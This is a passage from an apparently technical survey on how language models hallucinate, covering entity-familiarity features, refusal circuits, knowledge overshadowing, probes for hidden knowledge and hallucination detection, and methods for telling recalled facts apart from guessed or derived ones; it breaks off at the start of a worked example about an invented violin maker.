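An association becomes a hallucination when a model outputs something false or unsupported as fact. Activation alone is not a claim. If "Jordan" ranks high in a readout at the name "Michael Jordan", it may reflect his surname, a likely next word or the country Jordan, but even activation of the country would not be a claim that he comes from there.

His name can illustrate all four combinations of true or false and stated or unstated:

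| Attribute | Activated but not stated | Stated as fact |
|---|---|---|
| True | The prompt asks for his country, and "basketball" gains some probability | The prompt asks for his sport, and the model answers "basketball" |
| False | The prompt asks for his country, and "Jordan" gains some probability, but the model answers "the United States" | The prompt asks for his country, and the model answers "Jordan" |

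Only the answer "Jordan" is a hallucination. The unstated associations are realistic, since Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that promote "basketball" and "Jordan" from his name.

A true answer can also be unsupported. Suppose a model answers "basketball" for every athlete it doesn't recognize. It will sometimes be right, and a benchmark that checks only whether answers are correct will count those cases as knowledge. It therefore matters what makes a model answer instead of saying that it doesn't know.

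### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal that separates entities a model knows from entities it doesn't. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

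They then applied sparse autoencoders to the vector at the last token of each name. For each feature $j$, they calculated a separation score:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of known or unknown entities on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, then chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types. This ruled out features that worked only for films, for example. They found a feature for unknown entities the same way, with the sign of the score reversed.

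The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

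To see whether the features affect refusals, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity direction to the activations, the model refused almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common. In one example, the model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer after the researchers added the known-entity direction.

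The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors, so these results show what the directions can do at extreme strength. A removal experiment is better evidence of what they normally do. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. Steering had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

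Recognition also affects how much information the model extracts from a name. In the smaller model, heads that extract attributes paid more attention to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for famous names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. A model that doesn't recognize a name may therefore be less likely to extract whatever associations the name's vector contains.

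### A refusal that familiarity switches off

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it wrote "Pickleball". Training on text rewards guesses like this because the next words in such a sentence usually name a sport. In a chat, the same model apologized and said it had no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

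The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that are active in any conversation with a user, so refusal seems to be the default. Unfamiliar names strengthen them, and familiar names or topics inhibit them. In a much simplified form,

$$\text{refusal} = d + u - k$$

where $d$ is the default, $u$ is the contribution of an unfamiliar name, and $k$ is the inhibition from a familiar one. With invented numbers, Batkin might give $2 + 1 - 0 = 3$, which leads to an apology, and Michael Jordan might give $2 + 0 - 4 = -2$, which allows an answer.

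Interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with words like "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to name Jordan's sport, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the normal activations. The circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism.

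The sum above doesn't depend on whether the model knows the particular fact. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the field that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

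Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and strongly inhibiting them eventually produced a refusal. This suggests that the model recognized his name, which reduced its tendency to refuse, and then used his association with deep learning to pick a plausible paper. The association was accurate, but the model wrongly treated it as authorship. This single case doesn't show how many hallucinations arise this way.

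### Does recognition go beyond the name?

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports linear directions that indicate whether a model can recall a particular fact about an entity, not just whether it recognizes the entity. A signal based only on the familiarity of a name would be the same for Karpathy's field, which the model can recall, and his publications, which it can't.

How often models hallucinate also depends on the relation they are asked about. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented entities, using 15 relations, so the right response was to refuse. Models more often made up an answer rather than refusing when a linear map approximated the relation well. Such a map returns an answer even for a person who doesn't exist, which would explain the pattern. This is an interpretation of a correlation, since a relation's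 linearity may go together with other properties, such as how easy its answers are to guess.

Refusing and knowing may also be quite separate inside a model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this with 784 questions, many of them about events after the models' training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei used the vector at the end of the question to find a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers, then added that direction to the model's activations. Nearly all of its responses to the questions it had got wrong then began like refusals, but only about a third were refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer.

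Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of refusals. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how the response begins, not whether the model can recall the fact. All the models in Kazei's experiments had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the mechanism may differ in larger ones.

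Models differ in whether they refuse to answer questions about unfamiliar names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a range of models about people, some of them obscure. One group often answered that the person was unknown, while another always wrote a confident biography. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that refuses when an entity seems unfamiliar will refuse more often about obscure entities, including ones it could have answered questions about.

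### When a stronger association wins

A model can also hallucinate about something it knows. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates two kinds of error. In a *confabulation*, the model keeps giving a wrong answer even when the prompt or the method of generating text changes, presumably because it lacks the fact or can't access it. In a *semantic illusion*, associations in the prompt lead the model to a wrong answer, though it can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly at other times. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, since nobody can try every possible prompt.

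One source of such errors is *knowledge overshadowing*, in which one condition in a prompt outweighs another. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced the term in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). In a later example, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un". He fits "famous" and "North Korea", which outweighed "singer".

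In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial facts made of randomly chosen tokens. Each popular fact shared some tokens with a rarer one, and the remaining tokens in each determined the right output, $Y_a$ for the popular fact and $Y_b$ for the rare one. All the training data was true by construction, so the researchers could rule out false training text as the cause of any errors.

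They measured how often the model gave the popular output $Y_a$ to a prompt about the rare fact, relative to how often it gave it correctly:

$$R = \frac{P(Y_a \mid \text{shared tokens and rare tokens})}{P(Y_a \mid \text{shared tokens and popular tokens})}$$

If a model gave $Y_a$ on 90% of popular prompts and 45% of rare ones, $R$ would be 0.5. The researchers varied the ratio $P$ of popular to rare examples from 2:1 to 100:1 and found that $R$ rose with its logarithm:

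$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Increasing the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 would therefore add as much to the hallucination rate as increasing it from 5:1 to 50:1. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because $R$ would eventually exceed the maximum possible rate.

$R$ also rose with the logarithm of the prompt's relative length, which is its total length divided by the length of the part specific to the rare fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", "singer" is one of seven words, so the relative length is 7. More surprisingly, $R$ rose with model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress common patterns more efficiently and lose some of the distinctions that rare facts depend on. The artificial facts had no meaning that could help a model distinguish them, so the effect of size may differ for real facts.

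Their remedy masks part of the prompt, such as "singer", compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the mask, and then boosts whatever the masked words made more likely. This improved results by 13.1% to 27.9% on three benchmarks without further training, which suggests that the rarer knowledge isn't always lost. The models must have had some of the relevant information but given it too little weight.

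Associations can affect when a model refuses to answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on data in which some features of people were correlated with the answers, and varied the correlation's strength. Such a correlation gives a model a plausible answer even about people it has no information about. The stronger the correlation was, the less often the models refused to answer questions about such people.

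### Associations that add up to a wrong answer

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give a more general account of these errors. They study *subsequences*, which are tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence $\tilde{s}$ of the input and a subsequence $\tilde{o}$ of the output is

$$\Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s}) = \log \frac{P(\tilde{o} \text{ in output} \mid \tilde{s} \text{ in input})}{P(\tilde{o} \text{ in output})}$$

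If the input words make the output words ten times as likely, $\Psi$ is $\log 10$. If they have no effect, it is zero.

In one example, the open model Olmo-7B describes a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*, then names him as Elton John. Elton John wasn't born in New York, but he wrote songs for the film. Adding the sentence about *The Lion King* made his name more likely, even though the sentence only says that the singer never watched it. A correct answer would have been Elvis Crespo, whose name starts with the same token, "El".

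If the subsequences act independently, their associations add up:

$$\log P(\tilde{o} \mid \text{prompt}) = \log P(\tilde{o}) + \sum_{\tilde{s}} \Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s})$$

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the competition between the singers might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Elton John | Elvis Crespo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 0.1% |
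| "Singer" | × 5 | × 5 |
| "Born in New York" | × 0.5 | × 4 |
| "Lion King" | × 8 | × 1 |
| Result | 20% | 2% |

"Born in New York" counts against Elton John, but not enough to outweigh his fame and the link to the film. The independence assumption is unrealistic, because the meaning of "New York" depends on whether the singer was born there or only performed there. The sum is more useful for thinking about competing associations than for predicting a model's output.

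Attribution methods usually estimate how much each word in a single prompt contributed to the answer. Sun and colleagues instead put parts of the prompt into many randomly generated contexts and check which parts keep producing the same false answer. They report that this method identifies more of the words that cause hallucinations than standard methods do, and that the associations it finds also appear in Olmo's training data.

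$\Psi$ would also be high for true associations, because it measures how strongly words go together, not whether the resulting statement is true. "Beats Music" makes "Apple" more likely, which leads to the right answer when someone asks who owns Beats Music. An association like the one between koalas and eucalyptus can support a correct answer about what koalas eat and an odd answer about what a man who likes koalas eats.

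### The right answer inside, the wrong one outside

A model can also favour the right answer internally while writing a wrong one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this "hidden knowledge" in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who made a product, which label released a musician's records and who wrote a book.

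For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. They then scored every candidate in several ways, and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs in the right order}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

External scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions about the same four relations.

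For example, they asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
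| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would usually have answered "BMW", but the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external score for every model and relation. The average relative gap was 40% (for instance, 0.7 compared with 0.5). It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

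These results are good evidence that a wrong answer doesn't prove a lack of knowledge, but they don't show that the right answer was active before the model answered. The probe scored each candidate after the researchers had put it in the input, so the model only had to recognize "Volvo Buses", not recall it. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which the external scores didn't use, so part of the gap may come from what the probe learned about the four kinds of question. For example, it could have learned that a product's name often includes its manufacturer's name, which would favour Volvo here.

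Studies that track the right answer through a model's layers avoid including it in the input. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) examined errors on facts that the models knew. The correct answer reached the top rank across the layers 30% of the time when the output was wrong, compared with 78% when it was right. In most of these errors, then, the recall itself seems to have failed, since the readout gives little sign that the model found the right answer and discarded it.

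*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes eight hallucinations to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.97. For some well-known subjects, such as Waterloo, the model favored a wrong answer over the right one in the late layers. For more obscure subjects, the paper concludes that the model never had the fact and built a plausible answer from related words. The eight examples were selected, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

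### Can activations separate recall from false association?

If a model's activations differ between correct answers and hallucinations, a probe could warn users before they rely on a false answer. Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

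Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets. Probes on the best layers reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on held-out examples. Ferrando and colleagues got a lower score, 0.732, when they used a single sparse autoencoder feature to predict errors in a small Gemma model before it answered.

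As with the probes for users' attributes, some of this accuracy may come from the wording alone. Kazei therefore compared probes with simple classifiers that had only the question's text and basic information about it, such as its topic. The probe was at most about 3 percentage points better at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 21 to 25 points better on two other datasets, so some models seem to have information about their own accuracy that isn't apparent from the question.

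A detector doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the text, which is another reason for caution. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used the activations of a separate model that only read the output. After training on one dataset, its probes reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on questions and answers from another, although they did worse on dialogue and summaries. Such probes are useful for checking text from models with private weights. But because they never had access to the writing model's activations, the signal they detect can't be that model's internal record of having guessed.

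Transfer to new material also varies widely:

- *HACK* (2025) studied cases where a model hallucinates despite knowing the answer. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B lost less than 5% when the researchers changed the prompt but kept the same set of trivia questions.
- In Kazei's experiments, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common outcome when it moved to a different dataset. The probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs.
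- *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors trained on one domain didn't generalize to others.
- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B that scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they had trained on. One, trained on a special kind of lying, scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

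The last result suggests that a general direction for truth may exist, but that training on one kind of example often finds a narrower one. Different errors may also have separate signals. *HalluSAE* (2026) found some sparse autoencoder features that were active when a model substituted a wrong number and others when it substituted a wrong entity. Kazei looked for a single feature for made-up answers in Qwen3-1.7B and didn't find one.

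False associations are probably the hardest errors to detect, because a model learns them from co-occurrence in text, just as it learns true ones. A strong link between Karpathy and a famous paper may mean that he wrote it, taught it, or works in the same field. We can't infer which from the strength of the activation, and a model may activate a widely repeated false claim more strongly than a little-known fact.

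*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated hallucinations that follow a learned association with the entity from those that don't, and found that the first kind largely resembles true recall inside the model. The researchers then trained models to refuse, using 1,000 hallucinations without such an association and 1,000 correct answers. The models refused only 28% of the time on hallucinations based on associations, and only 33% in another training setup. A safeguard trained on made-up facts about people like Michael Batkin may therefore miss the claim that Michael Jordan comes from Jordan.

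## How can recall be told apart from knowledge the training data did not contain?

When a model says that the mother tongue of the economist Jean-Baptiste Say was French, it may never have processed a text that says so. An attribute that a model gives can come from four sources:

- *Stated*: a training document says that Say's mother tongue was French.
- *Derived*: no document says it, but several together imply it. For example, one says that Say was born in Lyon, and another says that people in Lyon speak French.
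- *Guessed*: the model has learned that men called Jean-Baptiste usually speak French.
- *Supplied*: the prompt contains the answer, or facts from which it follows.

Strictly speaking, a model can recall only attributes stated in its training text. Derived and guessed attributes also depend on the weights, but the training text didn't state them about Say. The answer is "French" in all four cases, so a correct answer doesn't show which source it came from. Two sources can also contribute to the same answer.

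*Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists facts that are "absent yet predictable" in various languages, meaning a multilingual model gets them right even though its training text in that language lacks them. The example for Afrikaans and Croatian is Say's mother tongue. The model may have learned it from text in another language or guessed it from his first name. One of the Italian examples is that Vernon Carroll Porter was born in Cleveland. This is better evidence of knowledge from another language, because his name doesn't suggest that city.

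### Names that give the answer away

*E-BERT* (2019) points out that models can score well on LAMA, a test in which they fill in the blanks in factual sentences, by guessing from names. For example, people with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian. The paper introduces a smaller test, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), which leaves out questions that names give away. For a question about the actor Jean Marais, the researchers asked the language model BERT whether "Jean" and "Marais" were common French names. They dropped the question if BERT associated either name with France.

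Scores fell sharply on the part of the test drawn from the Google-RE dataset. According to *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), the model KEPLER-Wiki fell from 7.3 to 3.3 and another model, K-Adapter, from 7.0 to 3.7. On the T-REx part, K-Adapter's drop was proportionally smaller, from 29.1 to 23.0. Some of these drops may have other causes, since the remaining questions could also be about more obscure people.

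The same problem affects the evidence for enrichment. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that Geva and colleagues had used to study recall, all of which GPT-2 answers correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shallow cues such as names, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for GPT-2 to have memorised. The two groups may overlap, so between 42% and 72% of the prompts are doubtful examples of recall. Geva and colleagues' averages may therefore combine results from recall and guessing.

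Saynova and colleagues built cleaner sets of prompts for GPT-2 and two Llama 2 models. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. To collect guesses, they asked about invented people and kept confident answers that a single cue could explain. They counted an answer as recall if it was confident and correct, concerned a popular fact, and showed no sign of such a cue. Only 191 facts met this standard for GPT-2, and 601 for the larger Llama model.

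They then added noise to the name and restored one part of the network at a time. Middle MLP sublayers mattered most for recalled facts, while late MLP sublayers at the last token were critical for guesses. This difference isn't specific enough to tell recall from guessing, because middle MLP sublayers also mattered in ordinary sentences that didn't call for a fact. Some of the difference may also come from how familiar the names were, since the recalled facts were about popular subjects and the cue-based guesses were about invented people.

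Invented people are still useful as negative controls. No training document can state a fact about someone who doesn't exist, so a model's answers show how often and what it guesses. Even these guesses may draw on memories of real people, since *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses a model's associative memory to predict nationality from names. Events after the training cutoff work similarly. For example, Ferrando and colleagues used newly released songs to study unknown entities.

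Made-up names and events after the training cutoff can both fail as controls. A made-up name may belong to a real person, and a model can identify the host of a later Olympics from an announcement made years earlier. Developers may also add newer text in later rounds of training, so a model may know about events after its published cutoff.

### Biographies with known contents

Researchers who write the whole training text know exactly what it states. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The researchers picked each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer independently at random, and the employer determined the city of work. Anya's employer therefore can't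 be inferred from her name, and a model that hasn't learned the fact can do little better than guess the most common employer.

They trained small models from scratch on these biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Every model had received the biographies of the people in the test, but not any questions about them. Accuracy depended heavily on how the biographies were written:

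| Biographies per person | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| One, with the six facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The model in the top row had memorised its text. During training, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Most of its few correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name.

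Probes on the final layer help explain the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models a biography and tried to decode each attribute at several points in the text. In models trained on one biography per person, they could decode the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. These models had apparently learned to predict "Meta" from all the earlier facts together, such as the birth date and MIT, instead of from the name "Anya Briar Forger". In models trained on five varied biographies per person, they could decode all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had given any of them.

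This is unusually clean evidence that a name can bring up attributes nobody has asked for. The preceding text contained no other facts about the person, and the attributes could not be guessed from the name. The probe probably did not memorise the answers itself, because the same kind of probe failed on the model trained on one biography per person. The result shows that the attributes could be decoded from the model's activations, but not that they were prominent there or affected its output.

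The order of facts can also create direct links between attributes. In another version, the university always came before the subject, while the position of the pair varied. The probes predicted the subject much better once the university had appeared. The model had linked the two attributes even though the researchers had chosen them independently.

How well a model recalls facts about one person also depends on its training text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a training set in which everyone else had only one. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities alone. Its accuracy on questions about everyone else rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. Training on varied text about some people evidently taught the model to attach facts to names in general.

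A model's failure to answer is poor evidence that its training text lacked the fact, because models can encode facts that they don't recall, as Calderon and colleagues found. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) report another such failure in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*. Their models learned facts from artificial text, but couldn't work out from examples in a prompt which type of attribute to give until they were fine-tuned.

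The main weakness of these experiments is that their facts are random, while real facts are often related. A person's birthplace, language and name usually go together, so a model trained on ordinary text can often guess or derive a fact it doesn't recall. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a version of the biographies in which the facts are unrelated, so that the model can't infer one from another. This design isolates recall well, but it can't measure how much of a commercial model's apparent knowledge comes from recall.

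### Searching the training text

Researchers can search the training text of a few models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its OLMo models, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches these trillions of tokens for the longest stretches of a model's output that also occur there word for word. It then ranks the documents that contain them.

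Exact matching can miss a source that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a rival method, because the changed names broke the text into short pieces that many documents shared.

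A similar problem probably arises with facts stated in ordinary language. Suppose a model writes "Say's mother tongue was French", and its only source was a biography that says "He grew up speaking French". The tool might find "mother tongue was French" in documents about other people and miss the biography. Even an exact match wouldn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document.

Counting how often two names appear near each other is less sensitive to wording. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for 10,488 entities and attributes. For OLMo, they counted how often an entity and its attribute appeared in the same sequence of training tokens. For GPT-J, they counted the documents that contained both.

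They then fitted a linear map for each relation and used it to edit the entity's vector. An edit counted as a success if it changed the model's answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. In OLMo, the success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often entities and attributes appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the entity alone and 0.59 for that of the attribute alone.

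Success rates averaged more than 90% for relations whose pairs appeared together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Relations that reached the threshold early in training already had good linear maps then.

Recall can succeed below these thresholds. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples. The linear map for this relation worked only 44% of the time, which is another reason not to treat a failed readout as missing knowledge.

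Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequencies without access to the training text. They trained a regression on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, treating GPT-J's training text as if it were private. Its estimate of an attribute's total frequency was within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Estimates for pairs were barely better than this baseline, but the pair's frequency is the one that matters for judging whether a text is likely to have stated the fact. The estimates could also depend heavily on the example. For "Princess Diana", which appeared 27,094 times, the method estimated 5,826 appearances using Prince William and 131 using Prince Harry.

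### Conclusions that no document states

A model can derive a fact from its training text even when a search of that text finds no statement of it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by giving real cities invented names. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, and then asked it which city that was. The answer was Paris, but none of the fine-tuning documents contained that fact.

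Each distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance can decide between them. If $c_i$ is a known city and $d_i$ its stated distance, the best location $z$ is the one that fits all the distances most closely:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left(\text{dist}(z, c_i) - d_i\right)^2$$

GPT-3.5 may not have performed this calculation, but no single distance was enough to identify the city. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply copy a nearby city's location, and they added noise to the distances to prevent exact matches with text from its original training.

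The researchers trained ten models on five hidden cities, with 5,045 examples for each. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. To answer the food question, a model must combine the city it has inferred with facts from its original training, so the task resembles the successful two-hop experiments that joined an invented fact to a real one.

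To check that the models weren't just inclined to say "Paris", the researchers asked the same questions with the labels of the other hidden cities. The models did consistently better with the right label. Another test suggests that the models drew the conclusion during fine-tuning, not when they answered. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in a prompt and didn't allow written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. It had far fewer statements to work with than in fine-tuning, but increasing the number from 10 to 200 hardly helped.

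In a task with coins, the answer is even harder to find in a few documents. Researchers trained models on individual flips and tested whether they could distinguish a coin that landed heads 70% of the time from one that landed heads 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence requires at least 122 flips. Judged by the probabilities they gave to the two options, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models identified the coin correctly.

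Models also learned hidden arithmetic functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. They could sometimes give the input when asked about an output, although they had trained only in the opposite direction. This need not contradict the reversal curse, because a model that has identified the function as "add 14" can use subtraction it learned earlier, whereas an arbitrary link between a person and a description has no such rule to reverse.

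The training text in these experiments was much more uniform than ordinary text, and the results were unreliable on the harder tasks. Later work has found related effects with less artificial material. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several, including models that described their own code as insecure after training on insecure code. It traces the term "out-of-context reasoning" to a 2023 paper that also used it for recalling a specific fact from training. In that broad sense, the term covers both facts stated in the training text and facts derived from it, so out-of-context reasoning isn't always evidence that a model went beyond its training text.

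### Guesses from categories and from similarity

Researchers can test what a model guesses from a name by inventing a person. To test what a model guesses about kinds of things, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra invented a property in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024). They told a model that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are daxable too. The word has no meaning, so the model can't have learned the answer in training and can only use what it knows about birds and robins.

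A model that relies on categories should answer yes for every bird and no for everything else. One that relies on similarity should be more likely to answer yes for a robin than for a penguin, and might also answer yes for a bee. On one of the study's measures, based on people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out, bees score 0.92 for similarity to birds and penguins only 0.82.

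The researchers tested four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 4,032 pairs. Each pair was a category and an item, and the item belonged to the category in half of them. With the similarity measure based on people's judgments, the models gave the answer that fits the category in 79% to 85% of cases (chance is 50%). Their probability of saying yes also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68. Members tend to resemble their category, so part of this correlation may reflect membership. But the models were also more likely to say yes to similar members than to dissimilar ones.

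The researchers tested whether the models represent category membership separately from similarity. They looked for a part of the activations that encodes judgments such as "a robin is a kind of bird", then copied it from one prompt to another. The answer changed as predicted in 80% to 85% of cases on a balanced set of pairs, but in only 63% to 67% on the most difficult pairs, which were dissimilar members of a category and similar non-members. That part of the activations was therefore also sensitive to similarity.

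They conclude that category and similarity are entangled inside the models, but the evidence depends on the measure of similarity. With a text-based measure, the results fell only from 86–90% to 81–85%. The experiment also gives a new property to familiar things, so it doesn't directly show how a model assigns familiar properties to an invented animal.

Still, if similarity has the same effect there, a model may add an unmentioned attribute because of a loose resemblance, even when the category rules it out. A good control would include things that resemble members of the category but don't belong to it. If a model says that an invented insect has feathers because its description sounds like a bird, it isn't recalling a fact about that insect or even about insects.

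### Relations that only the prompt contains

Models can also infer attributes from facts in the prompt, without stored facts about the entities. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models two statements, such as "Alice has a daughter Beth" and "Beth has a daughter Carol", then asked about relationships the prompt didn't state, such as Alice being Carol's grandmother.

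One study tested 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters in 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and biological networks. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so their answers didn't depend on anything they had learned about those names. The prompt supplied the facts, but the models needed rules learned in training to combine them, such as what a grandmother is.

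The researchers also tested whether a model stores such a relationship as an attribute at the person's name, as it seems to do with facts from training. They recorded the activations for a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" in the original family with those at "Eve". If Eve's vectors contained the attribute "has mother Daisy", the model should treat Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter.

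According to Qin and colleagues, the vector at a name is roughly the sum of two parts:

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

$n$ is the name and $s$ is the person's place in the family. Beth and Eve have different names but the same place, so the replacement changes only the name. The researchers also used other prompts to estimate the difference between two places. When they added this difference to one person's vectors and subtracted it from another's, the model behaved as if the two people had swapped places.

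This suggests a way to distinguish attributes supplied in the prompt from those stored in the model. If an experimenter moves the vector at "Merkel" into a sentence about someone else, facts like "German" should move with it. If the prompt has just described her family, her general role in it should also move, but not the names of her relatives. This is still a prediction, because none of the studies described here has calibrated a single test of this kind on both sorts of knowledge.

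### Working through an invented person

Suppose a researcher invents a violin maker called Ottavia Bellandri, and a model completes "Ottavia Bellandri's mother tongue is" with "Italian". The same tests would apply to a real but obscure person:

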